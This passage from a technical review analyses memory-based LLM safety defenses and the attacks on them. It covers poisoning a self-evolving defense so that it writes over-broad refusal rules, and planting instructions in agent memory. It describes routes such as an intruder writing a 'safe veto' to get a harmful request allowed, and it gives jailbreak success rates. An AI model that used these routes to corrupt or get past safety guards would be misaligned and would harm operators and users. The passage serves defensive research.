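The size of the effect is uncertain. The success rate was 36% in the first main batch, 52% in a second batch of ten repetitions, and 26.7% in a small pilot. The model's answers varied between runs even though the researchers had set its sampling temperature to zero, which should make answers nearly repeatable. However, every poisoned repetition in both main batches scored lower than the clean store.

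Further poisoned runs did not broaden the rule, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating the attack. The rule remained in the store while SED handled later, harmless tasks. Success on legitimate tasks recovered to between 60% and 65%, but requests to add several people at once were still affected. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found similar persistence in ordinary agent memory. A safety reminder placed before and after the user's prompt made agents less likely to save planted rules but barely reduced the effect of rules already in memory.

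It makes sense for SED's synthesizer to write broad rules, since a rule about one exact incident would miss the next variant. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes another self-evolving defense that favors broad rules. Its instructions tell the rule-writing model to broaden an existing rule to cover a new failure, to treat a rule that fits only the exact scenario as a mistake, and to keep the set of general rules as small as possible. This approach narrows coverage gaps but risks blocking more legitimate work.

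### Agents that resisted the injection

The attack needs an agent that obeys the hidden instruction, because otherwise no harmful run occurs and SED has nothing to learn from. Noor and Jiang screened five models with injections in the Slack setting and a banking setting.

| Protected model | Slack injection followed | Banking injection followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
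| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Not run in this screen | 0 of 16, in a separate screen |

On gpt-oss-120b, the synthesizer sometimes wrote a narrow rule and sometimes a broad one, which made the effect less consistent than on Nemotron.

The results for the other three models are encouraging but do not show that those models are immune. A single success is enough to create the rule, and an attacker can leave the same text in many places. If an injection works 1% of the time, a test with 16 attempts will most likely record no successes, but an attacker whose text is read 200 times has an 87% chance of at least one.

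### Attacks on SED that failed

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, all through its normal inputs:

- They tried to get the attacker's own instructions copied into a rule. The synthesizer turned the run into a defensive rule and left the instructions out.
- They added extra memories to push a useful rule out of the search results. The rule still ranked high because the search goes by relevance, not by age or number.
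- They introduced related rules, hoping that the organizer would merge them into an unsafe one. It kept or strengthened the defensive rule.
- They planted false reports of harmful actions, such as fake audit logs and receipts. The judge was not fooled in any of ten cases, though it did detect real harmful actions.
- They split a harmful outcome into steps that looked innocent one by one. The judge recognized the combined harm in all three cases.

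The fake reports matter most when the attacker is an outsider. If they had worked, an outsider could have taught SED false lessons even when the agent resisted every injection. The judge prevented this, at least in ten cases, by evaluating actions rather than claims about them.

The failure of the extra memories is weaker evidence, because adding a large number of less relevant memories does not test crowding. None of the five attacks wrote directly to the database, so Noor and Jiang did not test an intruder like Membrane's.

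### Bad rules without an attacker

SED can also poison its own store through its judge's false alarms. Le and colleagues saw this on AgentHarm. Noor and Jiang saw it when the agent added an internal colleague, summarized a restricted channel for someone allowed to read it, or made an authorized change to a record. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, and their clean store caused no refusals in the main test.

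Rules learned from real attacks can also make an agent worse at harmless tasks, even when the judge makes no mistake. Le and colleagues let SED learn from the harmful half of AgentHarm and then applied the resulting 14 rules to the harmless half. Refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%, and the average task score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. On harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, 40 rules lowered the share that the agent answered from 97.6% to 96.0%. These losses are small compared with those in the poisoning trial, but they are averages over many kinds of request, whereas Noor and Jiang measured only the kind of task that the bad rule covered.

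### Two repairs

Defenses against SED's over-broad rule should intervene when the rule is written, as Dash and colleagues recommend for agent memory in general. Filtering the agent's input for lies would not prevent the rule, because the attack and the verdict are both genuine. Weighting rules by their provenance would not help either, because SED's own synthesizer wrote this one. Noor and Jiang tested two repairs at the writing stage.

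The simpler repair uses Membrane's idea of pairing. The synthesizer receives the harmful run along with a similar legitimate one, as an example of what the rule must still allow. Someone has to choose the legitimate run by hand.

The other repair, a broadness gate, makes up its own examples:

1. A model writes eight legitimate requests that involve the same type of action as the attack.
2. Software checks whether the proposed rule covers an action, such as adding a user, without considering who asked for it. A model also checks whether the rule would block any of the eight requests.
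3. If either check finds the rule too broad, the synthesizer narrows it, at most twice.
4. The gate accepts the narrowed rule if it still detects the original attack. If every version remains too broad, the gate keeps the narrowest one that detects the attack and logs the case.

The table gives the share of legitimate tasks completed. The gpt-oss-120b column covers only two tasks because the model did not reliably complete the others even with a clean store.

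| Store | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| Poisoned, matched counterexample | 82% | 72% |
| Poisoned, broadness gate | 88% | 60% |

No injection succeeded under any of these conditions. Both repairs recovered much of the lost work, but neither is clearly better. The gate's lead on Nemotron is small enough to be due to chance, and the other repair did better on gpt-oss-120b.

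On one task, where the user asked to add several people at once, Nemotron succeeded in eight of ten repetitions with the gate and three of ten with the single counterexample. The gate's practice requests included bulk additions, single additions and invitations. A model wrote these requests without access to the test tasks, but their categories closely matched the tests. The gate might do worse with an action whose legitimate uses are harder to list.

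Of the 25 rules that the gate examined, 15 were already narrow enough, nine became so after rewriting and one stayed too broad. That rule does not account for all the remaining refusals. In some cases, a rule correctly exempted authorized users, but the agent still refused because the request closely resembled the attack. An operator cannot find this problem by reading the rule and would have to run the agent with the new rule in place, as the trial copies in *SHE* do.

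### Poison in ordinary agent memory

Attackers have had a different kind of success against agents that keep a general-purpose memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks a single piece of planted text through five memory systems. The attacker adds the text to one tool result in the agent's first session and does nothing more. The agent then continues with ordinary office, travel, banking or Slack tasks. After each task, the researchers check whether the agent retrieved the text and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

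The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna. The first figure in each cell is for basic planted text, and the second is for text that another model tuned to the memory system.

| Memory system | Text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the attack worked | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
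| Graphiti | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

Four of the five systems stored the basic text almost every time, but the results differ widely because of how the systems handle the text after storing it. Graphiti, for example, stores whole episodes but returns only extracted facts about how things are related, and these facts can omit the planted instruction.

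Tuning helped most by making the agent more likely to follow the text after retrieving it. In Letta, tuning raised the share of tasks that retrieved the text by only about seven points, but once the text was in the prompt, the agent followed it in 64.1% of tasks, up from 23.6%. Membrane's trial did not include such tuning, so its low attack success may partly reflect weaker attackers.

The planted text also spread, because an agent that acts on it may save a record of what it did, and that record repeats the instruction. In A-MEM, the agent retrieved at least one such copy in 62.8% of the tasks where it retrieved tuned text, compared with 39.7% for basic text. Deleting the original entry would leave these copies in place. SED may have a similar problem if its organizer has merged a bad rule into others.

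Competition from other memories weakens the attack. Yang and colleagues also gave the agents about 50 sessions of harmless history before the planted text arrived. In those tests, which mixed tasks from all four settings, the attack worked in at most 5.3% of later tasks for any system and in none for Letta, but it succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs with Memora. A defensive store with a few dozen rules offers less competition than 50 sessions of memory, so it may be less protected.

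In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent poisoned text through emails and calendar invitations. They tested 16 scenarios on five agents and four language models. The agents stored the poisoned text about 98% of the time, and the stored text changed an agent's behavior about 60% of the time on average (the activation rate).

ExpeL was the least vulnerable agent, with activation rates of 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues attribute this to its design, which treats memories as examples of earlier work rather than established facts. The finding supports Choi and colleagues' view that an entry does less harm when the model can disregard it. But ExpeL followed 92% of ordinary prompt injections in a separate test, so its design does not generally protect against planted text.

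The researchers also tested a defense with two parts, a policy for saving memories and a screen for retrieved ones. The strictest saving policy scores each memory on seven points, including its source and its potential for harm. It reduced the share of planted text saved to an average of 15% on three of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, still saved 77%. Adding the retrieval screen brought attack success below 12% on average for the three larger models and to 20% for Llama. The agents' answers became only slightly less accurate. None of the attackers knew about the defense, and Torres and colleagues expect that one who did might get around it.

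Wording mattered even more for the detector PromptArmor than in MPBench. PromptArmor caught 85% of payloads written as instructions but only 6% of those written as polite descriptions.

### Why guards mostly lose availability

An attacker who poisons a personal agent's memory can redirect its emails. In the trials on Membrane and SED, attackers caused refusals but hardly any successful jailbreaks or injections. Part of the difference comes from what each system stores. A personal agent's memory contains facts and procedures that lead to actions, while SED's learning process writes restrictions, which block legitimate work when the model overgeneralizes them. Noor and Jiang contrast this with SkillPoison, a 2026 attack on agents that learn skills from successful tasks. In that attack, the agent overgeneralizes a useful procedure and applies it where it does harm.

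Whether a planted cell changes a decision also depends on the odds the guard starts from. Suppose a guard puts the odds that a request is unsafe at 50 to 1 for a clearly harmful request and 1 to 3 for a harmless but sensitive one, and a planted cell can shift either by a factor of five. If a permissive cell lowers the odds for the harmful request to 10 to 1, the guard still refuses it, but if a restrictive cell raises the odds for the harmless request to 5 to 3, the guard now refuses it.

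*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that injected content can also make tool-using agents refuse safe requests directly, without a store, although the outcome varies with the model and the setting. The increase in false refusals from Membrane's jailbreak poison fits the same pattern. Text about attacks may make a guard more likely to refuse, even when the text's author intended the opposite.

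However, the explanation applies only to requests that the guard recognizes as harmful on its own. Without its store, Membrane's guard let through 52.8% of attacks on HarmBench, compared with 11.2% for the complete system. The guard therefore needs the sound cells to catch many disguised requests. An attacker who deleted those cells or crowded them out would weaken security without having to mislead the guard.

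The poisoning trial was a weak test of this possibility. Choi and colleagues added poison to a store that still held its sound cells. The ASR without poison was 2.1%, compared with an average of 9.1% in their main HarmBench tests, so the trial probably included fewer attacks that were close to succeeding. A permissive cell is most likely to change the outcome of those attacks.

Choi and colleagues also leave out an attacker who knows the guard's prompt and writes permissive cells to exploit it. The attacker may not need to steal the prompt, since the paper prints it and an operator might use it unchanged.

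When Membrane protects agents, a cell can include a "safe veto", a condition under which a suspicious-looking request is safe. The prompt instructs the guard to allow any request that clearly matches this condition, even if other signs suggest an attack, so this attacker could use a veto to get a harmful request allowed. The poisoning trial did not test this because it used HarmBench, which tests chat requests, and the cells for chat have no veto.

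An intruder could write a veto that describes their own planned request. The guard's prompt demands a close match, but an intruder who writes both texts can easily produce one. The critic might well keep the cell, because it is relevant to the request. A weight of 0.1 would stop the intruder if the store has enough vetted cells.

The outsider has a harder task, because Membrane's writer bases the veto on the harmless counterpart of each harmful request. In a deployment, a model would generate that counterpart from live traffic, so the outsider would gain some influence over the veto, and the resulting cell would have full weight. An intruder has a more direct route in SED, which adds its rules to the system prompt as mandatory instructions. For both systems, the finding that poisoning reduces availability but not security has been tested only against attackers who did not use these routes.

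## Benchmark tests: attacks the store has not seen

A store that nobody has poisoned can still fail when a new kind of attack arrives. The operator learns only that a harmful request succeeded, but this can happen for three reasons, and each calls for a different repair:

- The store has no relevant entry, so the operator needs to add one.
- The store has a relevant entry, but the search misses it. The operator needs to improve the search or reword the entry.
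- The search returns a relevant entry, but the model answers the harmful request anyway. The operator needs a better entry, a stronger model or another defense.

To find out why an attack succeeded, an operator can paste a suitable entry into the prompt by hand and repeat the attack. If it still succeeds, the entry is ineffective. If it fails, the operator can check whether the store already held such an entry, in which case the search missed it.

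Most benchmark tests report only ASR, which does not distinguish between the three causes. The table shows what each main test can detect. A held-out attack is one the researchers deliberately kept out of the store.

| Test | What the defense has when the attack arrives | What the test can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples in the Safety Context Retrieval (SCR) study | Refusals unrelated to the attack | A missing entry |
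| SCR after an update | 100 examples of the attack | A missed entry, through retrieval accuracy, or an ineffective one |
| Membrane against a held-out attack | Rules learned from other attacks | All three causes, but not separately |
| SafeHarbor with parts removed | Rules built from another dataset | A missed entry, when only the search changes |
| Self-Evolving Defense (SED) against adaptive attackers | Nothing at first, then rules from earlier successful attacks | All three causes, but not separately |

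### Defending after the first report

Two of the three new attacks in SCR's tests come from the benchmark that Peng and colleagues built in 2024 for *Rapid Response*. That benchmark gives a defense a few examples of each of six attack strategies, then tests it on fresh attacks that use the same strategies or altered versions of them. For example, one strategy encodes requests in a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes, and its altered version uses Morse code.

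With one example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut ASR by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones. An attacker who altered a known strategy therefore kept 6.4% of the earlier success rate, 16 times the 0.4% kept by an attacker who used one unchanged.

A model wrote up to 1,000 variants of each example, and without these variants the average ASR was 12% instead of about 1.3%. The guard that retrieved examples also had access to the variants. Its performance dropped less on altered strategies than that of text-pattern filters or a classifier trained on embeddings, perhaps because a model that reads examples can generalize beyond their wording.

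The altered attacks were still closely related to attacks the defense had observed. Peng and colleagues also caution that rapid response may be inadequate where one harmful answer can do great damage, because someone has to observe an attack before the defense can adapt to it.

Chen and colleagues first tested whether fixed examples would stop an attack that did not resemble them. They used Skeleton Key, which asks the model to attach a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing. The table gives the attack's success rate on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

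| Defense | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 42.9% | 65.3% | 53.4% |
| Fixed refusals of general requests | 32.6% | 48.0% | 41.2% | 40.6% |
| Fixed refusals of another jailbreak, ReNeLLM | 38.8% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| SCR, with Skeleton Key examples in the store | 10.2% | 32.6% | 18.4% | 20.4% |

Fixed examples cut the average only to about 41%, and the general refusals made the attack more successful on Qwen. Examples of refusing ReNeLLM worked no better than examples of refusing ordinary harmful requests, so an example of one jailbreak did little against a very different one.

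SCR halved the remaining rate, but this test did not measure resistance to new attacks. Chen and colleagues call the attacks "in-the-wild", but they added 100 samples of each to the store before testing on 100 others. The 20.4% therefore measures how well SCR responds once someone has discovered an attack and collected examples. Since retrieval was nearly perfect for Skeleton Key, most of the remaining successes point to ineffective entries.

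Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing attacks the store has not seen, although Chen and colleagues present it as a test of common attacks. The store held 50,000 plain harmful requests with refusals, but no examples of the jailbreaks in the test.

| Attack | No defense | Fixed refusals | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix optimized on other models | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
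| Fifty examples of harmful compliance | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| TAP, a branching search for better wordings | 29.8% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| PAIR, repeated rewording by another model | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |

A store can therefore offer some protection against a jailbreak it has no example of, as long as it covers the harmful topic. SCR did best against the suffix, which leaves the original request readable, and worst against PAIR, which rewrites the request. This is consistent with the search matching topics, though the experiment did not record which entries the search returned.

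Small differences between these rates may not mean much. For ReNeLLM on Qwen with four retrieved examples, the paper reports 15% in its main results and 21% in a later comparison.

Chen and colleagues also checked that SCR did not damage ordinary skills. Average scores rose from 64.4% to 68.0% in coding, fell from 70.3% to 69.1% in school mathematics and stayed at 63.3% in general knowledge. But neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often SCR refuses legitimate requests. A mathematics problem looks nothing like a jailbreak, so these scores could remain steady even if SCR refused sensitive but legitimate questions, such as a security engineer's. In the appendix, the researchers acknowledge that SCR may struggle with highly novel attacks that its store represents poorly.

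### Membrane against held-out attacks

In one experiment, Choi and colleagues filled Membrane's store from a single attack, froze it and tested it against a different attack. Averaged over all pairs of attacks, F1 was 80.8% on chat requests, compared with 92.8% when the store had learned from the same attack. On agent tasks, it was 69.5%, compared with 79.0%. Membrane therefore kept 87% to 88% of its same-attack F1.

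That summary overstates the store's usefulness, because a guard with no store also has an F1 well above zero. In the step-by-step test of Membrane's parts, the guard alone scored 60.5% on chat requests and 71.5% on agent tasks. On chat requests, a store built from a different attack added about 20 of the 32 points that a matching store would have added. On agent tasks it showed no clear benefit, since its score of 69.5% is slightly below that of the guard alone. The comparison is rough because the scores for the guard alone come from a later version and include harmful requests without a jailbreak, which should be easier to recognize.

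The other experiment used streams of requests. For each of six attacks, the researchers filled the store from the other five, then sent the held-out attack mixed with an equal number of harmless requests. They ran the test once with the store frozen and once with it learning. The guard decided on each request before the system could learn from it. Each cell in the table gives the rate with the frozen store, then the rate at the end of the learning stream.

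| Held-out attack | Chat: ASR | Chat: FRR | Agents: ASR | Agents: FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP, persuasive rewriting | 46.6% → 27.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, a growing library of strategies | 32.8% → 20.7% | 2.5% → 3.8% | 53.4% → 39.9% | 4.5% → 9.4% |
| PAIR | 17.2% → 16.4% | 5.0% → 5.1% | 42.0% → 23.2% | 4.0% → 10.7% |
| TAP | 15.9% → 8.0% | 2.8% → 4.5% | 27.8% → 14.3% | 9.1% → 15.1% |
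| FlipAttack, scrambled text | 15.0% → 0.7% | 5.0% → 4.8% | 33.0% → 6.5% | 8.0% → 17.6% |
| ReNeLLM | 13.4% → 3.2% | 2.8% → 3.6% | 31.2% → 1.8% | 7.4% → 13.0% |
| Average | 23.5% → 12.7% | 3.4% → 4.5% | 43.6% → 20.0% | 6.4% → 13.8% |

Results with the frozen store also differ between chat and agents. On chat requests, the guard without a store let through 52.8% of attacks, so rules from five other attacks cut the rate by more than half. On agent tasks, the guard without a store let through 36.2% of attacks and refused 14.3% of legitimate tasks. With the frozen store, it let through more attacks (43.6%) but refused fewer legitimate tasks (6.4%). The store seems mainly to have made the guard more permissive with agents, which helps honest users but does not protect against a new attack.

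Learning then cut the average ASR on agent tasks by more than half, but FRR returned to about its level without a store. The trade-off was clearest for persuasion, whose success rate on agents fell by 39.4 points while the guard ended up refusing about one legitimate task in six.

The lower rates apply only at the end of the stream, after as many as 176 attacks on agents. If the success rate of persuasion attacks had fallen steadily from 73.9% to 34.5%, about 95 of the 176 attempts would have succeeded. An operator whose losses come early would benefit little from the lower final rate.

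Some attacks remained hard to stop even when the store had already learned from them. With rules from all six attacks in a frozen store, Membrane still failed to stop 53.2% of persuasion attacks on agents, 44.3% of PAIR attacks and 42.8% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks. The undefended agent failed to refuse 96% to 99% of them. The store had learned from only 32 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts. More experience in the live streams lowered these rates to 34.5% for persuasion and 23.2% for PAIR, but only to 39.9% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Having too few examples may explain many of the persuasion and PAIR failures, but probably not those with AutoDAN-Turbo, which mixes many techniques.

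These rates count every harmful task that neither the guard nor the agent refused, even if the attack accomplished little. AgentHarm also grades how fully the agent carries out each harmful task. Under PAIR, Membrane cut the share of tasks that went ahead from 98.9% to 44.3%, but the average harm score fell only from 21.2% to 17.1%. Among the tasks that went ahead, the average score rose from 21.5% to 38.7%, so Membrane had mostly stopped attempts that would have achieved little anyway. Under persuasion, the harm score fell more, from 31.4% to 19.5%.

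Coverage also depends on the model that reads the rules. When Choi and colleagues repeated the chat tests with other models, AutoDAN-Turbo got past Membrane in 8.8% of attempts with Qwen3-32B, 20.5% with Qwen3-8B and 85.0% with Qwen3-4B. A rule that works with one model may fail with a smaller one, although the smaller model may also have written worse rules. GPT-5-Mini, with no guard or store, answered only 2.5% of AutoDAN-Turbo's chat requests, so replacing the model can sometimes stop more attacks than adding entries.

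### SafeHarbor on new datasets

Liu and colleagues built SafeHarbor's store of rules entirely from AgentAlign, a dataset with 4,956 harmful and 13,793 harmless or neutral requests to agents. They then tested it on two separate benchmarks, AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench, the second of which has 2,000 cases covering a wider range of risks. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate without SafeHarbor, followed by the rate with it.

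| Model | AgentHarm: harmful | AgentHarm: legitimate | Agent-SafetyBench: unsafe tasks that need tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% → 93.2% | 50.0% → 25.0% | 42.6% → 62.1% |
| Mistral-8B | 0.0% → 86.9% | 0.0% → 21.0% | 17.4% → 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 89.2% | 0.0% → 9.1% | 19.9% → 37.6% |

The rules transferred well to AgentHarm but much less well to Agent-SafetyBench, where 38% to 62% of unsafe tool tasks still went ahead. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of broad coverage, even when the store's entries come from a source other than that benchmark.

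Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using Qwen2.5-7B on AgentHarm. SafeHarbor normally groups its rules in a tree and searches for the right branch first. With a flat list instead, the model refused 48.9% of harmful tasks, down from 89.2%, and 37.3% of legitimate tasks, up from 9.1%. Since the change was to how the rules were organized, much of the loss probably came from the search missing good rules or returning bad ones.

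The refusal rate for harmful tasks fell to 67.6% without the final step, in which a model applies the retrieved rules to the request. Retrieving rules is therefore of limited use without a capable model to interpret them.

Adding machine-written variants of the attacks did not widen coverage on this benchmark. Without the variants, SafeHarbor refused slightly more harmful tasks (92.0%) but also far more legitimate ones (25.0%). Variants sharply reduced successful attacks in *Rapid Response*, but that experiment used them to fine-tune a guard and tested strategies that the variants directly imitated.

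### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Most of these tests used attacks that did not change in response to the defense. Choi and colleagues, for example, prepared their jailbreaks against the protected model and then used them unchanged against each guard. An adaptive attack uses the defended system's responses to improve the next attempt.

Le and colleagues tested SED on HarmBench against AutoDAN-Turbo, which adapts in this way, and X-Teaming, which also spreads its attack over several conversation turns. Both attacks could only send queries, and only a limited number for each harmful goal. The table compares SED with SafeHarbor, whose rules stayed fixed.

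| Protected model | Attack | No defense | SafeHarbor | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 93.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

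Tests with prewritten attacks would not have predicted the results on DeepSeek. When Le and colleagues used HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks on the same model, SafeHarbor let through only 9.6% and SED 3.1%. On GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which resist more attacks on their own, SED's lead over SafeHarbor is under four points in three of the four comparisons.

The comparison also does not isolate the value of continual learning. SafeHarbor's rules came from agent tasks, so many of them may not have fit HarmBench's chat requests, while SED learned from the attack it was facing. A fixed store built from similar chat attacks would have been a fairer baseline.

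A separate experiment on GLM-5.2 comes closer to that comparison. The researchers let SED learn from X-Teaming's attempts on 100 harmful goals, then stopped writing to the store. Over the whole stream, the attack succeeded on 23.4% of goals without a defense, 13.4% with the frozen store and 9.4% when SED kept learning, so most of the benefit came from the first 100 goals. But X-Teaming also produced the later attacks, so the experiment tests new goals from an attacker SED had already seen.

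SED's store starts empty, so early failures are part of how it works. In a run of 100 goals on DeepSeek, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without a defense, 93 with SafeHarbor and 10 with SED. Its successes against SED came on the earliest goals, with a few isolated ones later. They took a median of 11.5 attempts, compared with 3 on the undefended model and 4 on SafeHarbor, so an attacker with a higher limit on attempts might succeed more often.

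#### Verbatim records and distilled rules

Le and colleagues built up SED's memory in stages to find out which part stopped the attacks. Their tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and included RedCode, a benchmark of risky code execution.

| Memory | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Verbatim records of successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Rules distilled from the records | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
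| Rules organized into families | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

Distilled rules did better than verbatim records, and organizing the rules helped further. But the records alone account for about 70% of the total reduction in the two jailbreak columns and 83% in RedCode, whereas raw exchanges supplied only about a third of the gain in F1 in Membrane's chat tests. One possible reason for the difference is that SED faced a long run of attacks from a single source. Such attacks are likely to be similar, so an old record often matches the next attempt well. Rules should have a larger advantage when the next attack comes from a different source, but this experiment did not test that.

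#### No test across kinds of attack

Le and colleagues present SED as a defense whose lessons can carry over between kinds of attack, such as jailbreaks, prompt injections and requests for insecure code. However, they started each benchmark with an empty store, so no rules carried over from one benchmark to another. On AgentDojo, for example, SED cut the success rate of prompt injections from 49.0% to 0.42% by learning from AgentDojo's own tasks.

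Rules drawn from one kind of attack could easily fail against another, because a rule that calls for refusal suits a jailbreak but not an injection. Le and colleagues also acknowledge that SED's rules may not cover attacks that differ substantially from earlier failures.

### Whether new attacks reuse old strategies

Membrane's design is based on the view that most new attacks recombine a limited set of known techniques. Choi and colleagues cite *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 paper by Dabas and colleagues, as evidence. As Choi and colleagues describe it, the paper reconstructs unseen attacks from small combinations of skills found in earlier ones. If this holds generally, a store with an entry for each technique could cover most future attacks.

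Other papers expect less regularity. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* assumes that agents can fail in open-ended ways that nobody can fully list in advance. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a paper on defending models by changing their internal activations, argues that real jailbreaks keep evolving and often fall outside a defense's training data. Both papers use these claims to motivate a new defense, so neither is a direct test of them.

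The two views can be reconciled, because a new attack can combine old techniques and still differ greatly from every stored example. For a defender, whether the set of techniques is finite matters less than whether stored examples of the separate techniques still work against an attack that combines them.

The arrow model from earlier shows one way they might not. If each technique has its own arrow at right angles to the others, and an attack combines n techniques equally, the attack's cosine similarity to the entry for any one of them is 1/√n.

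| Techniques combined | Similarity to each single-technique entry | Above SED's default minimum of 0.70? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.71 | Barely |
| 3 | 0.58 | No |
| 4 | 0.50 | No |

In this simplified case, the store has an entry for every part of a three-part attack, but the search returns none of them. Real techniques overlap, which should raise the similarity scores, but the topic of the request would lower them. Membrane sets no minimum similarity, so it could still retrieve the entries, but its relevance critic and guard would have to recognize each technique in the combined attack.

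Adding an entry for each combination soon becomes impractical. Membrane's eight strategy families form only 28 pairs, which would fit within its limit of 200 cells, but the families are broad. The persuasion attack in its tests draws on 40 techniques, which alone form 780 pairs. Broader entries would reduce the number needed but risk blocking legitimate work, as the over-broad rule in the poisoning trial on SED did.

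Membrane's results on held-out attacks partly support the finite-set view. On chat requests, rules from five attacks helped against a sixth. Persuasion was still the hardest held-out attack, getting through 46.6% of the time. The store probably held some persuasion rules even then, because persuasion is one of Membrane's eight named families and TAP, which was in the store, also produces persuasive wording. If so, having an entry for the right family was not enough to stop the attack reliably.

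Membrane puts attacks that fit none of its eight families into a ninth category, with a short description of the strategy. Choi and colleagues suggest creating a new family when a pattern recurs there. An operator could also use this category to test the finite-set view. If the share of new attacks placed there shrinks over the years, the known families are covering more of what attackers do. This test would work only if the labeling model does not assign unfamiliar attacks to families they don't fit.

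The benchmarks also leave out some known attacks. Membrane lists priming over several turns as one of its families, but all six attacks in its tests used a single turn of English text. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* includes an attack that splits a harmful goal into a series of requests, each plausible by itself, and adapts each one to what has happened so far. A search that uses only the latest request could miss such an attack at every step, even if the store held a perfect description of the whole sequence.

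## Records over time and from deployed systems: outdated examples

A benchmark run ends after a few hundred or a few thousand requests, but an operator may keep a store for years. Over that time, entries that were correct when added can become outdated, even if nobody attacks the store.

### Three ways an entry goes stale

If the operator loosens its policy, a refusal stored under the old policy blocks requests that are now allowed. If the operator tightens its policy, an old example of a permitted answer, or one of Membrane's conditions for allowing a request, may let through something that is now forbidden.

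The protected model may change, and the prompt experiments showed that the same examples can have different effects on two versions of a model or under two system prompts. If the operator replaces the embedding model, they have to re-embed every entry, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. A cutoff such as SED's minimum similarity of 0.70 may also admit more or fewer entries than before.

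An entry may still be correct but match an attack that nobody uses anymore. This does little harm in a store of 50,000 entries. Membrane holds at most 200 cells, so an unused cell takes up space that a cell for a current attack could fill. But deleting it is risky, because attackers can go back to an old method once the store no longer covers it.

### A refusal that outlives its rule

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot that must refuse all questions about doses, and its example store holds two of these refusals. In June the pharmacy decides that the chatbot may give the doses printed on the leaflets of over-the-counter medicines. The operator rewrites the system prompt and adds one example of a permitted answer, but keeps the old refusals. A customer then asks how many ibuprofen tablets an adult can take in a day, and the question's embedding points at 10 degrees.

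| Entry | Direction | Cosine similarity | Retrieved with k = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old refusal: maximum dose of ibuprofen | 8° | 0.999 | Yes |
| Old refusal: doubling a dose of painkillers | 14° | 0.998 | Yes |
| New permitted answer: dose of an antihistamine | 25° | 0.966 | No |

The search compares only the directions of the embeddings, so it does not favor the newer entry. The old refusals displace the new example from the results, just as planted entries would.

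The odds calculation from the prompt experiments gives a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose the new system prompt alone puts the odds of answering at 9 to 1, and each refusal in the prompt divides the odds by three. Two refusals lower the odds to 1 to 1, so the chatbot turns away half of the customers who ask this permitted question. If the operator deletes either refusal, the permitted answer takes its place. If that example triples the odds, it cancels the remaining refusal and restores the odds to 9 to 1.

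Refusals that should be deleted are hard to find. A search for "dose" would miss some of them and would also return refusals that should stay, such as one to a person asking how much of a drug would kill someone. A refusal stored verbatim often gives no reason, so a reviewer may not know which policy it was based on. If the operator records the relevant policy clause with each entry, they can list the entries to review when that clause changes.

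An operator could instead let new evidence override old entries automatically, but then an attacker's false evidence could override them too. *RADAR*, by Chen, Lyu and colleagues, addresses this trade-off for systems that answer questions from web searches. Its method weighs earlier beliefs against newly retrieved documents to try to reject planted pages while accepting real changes in the facts.

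### Agents that copy their own records

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that reused records of their own past work over long runs. The agents kept these records as ordinary working memory, not as a defense, but like systems with defensive stores, they retrieved past examples by similarity and put them in the prompt.

The researchers tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model:

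- A health-records agent wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about patient data. It started with 100 records and retrieved four for each question.
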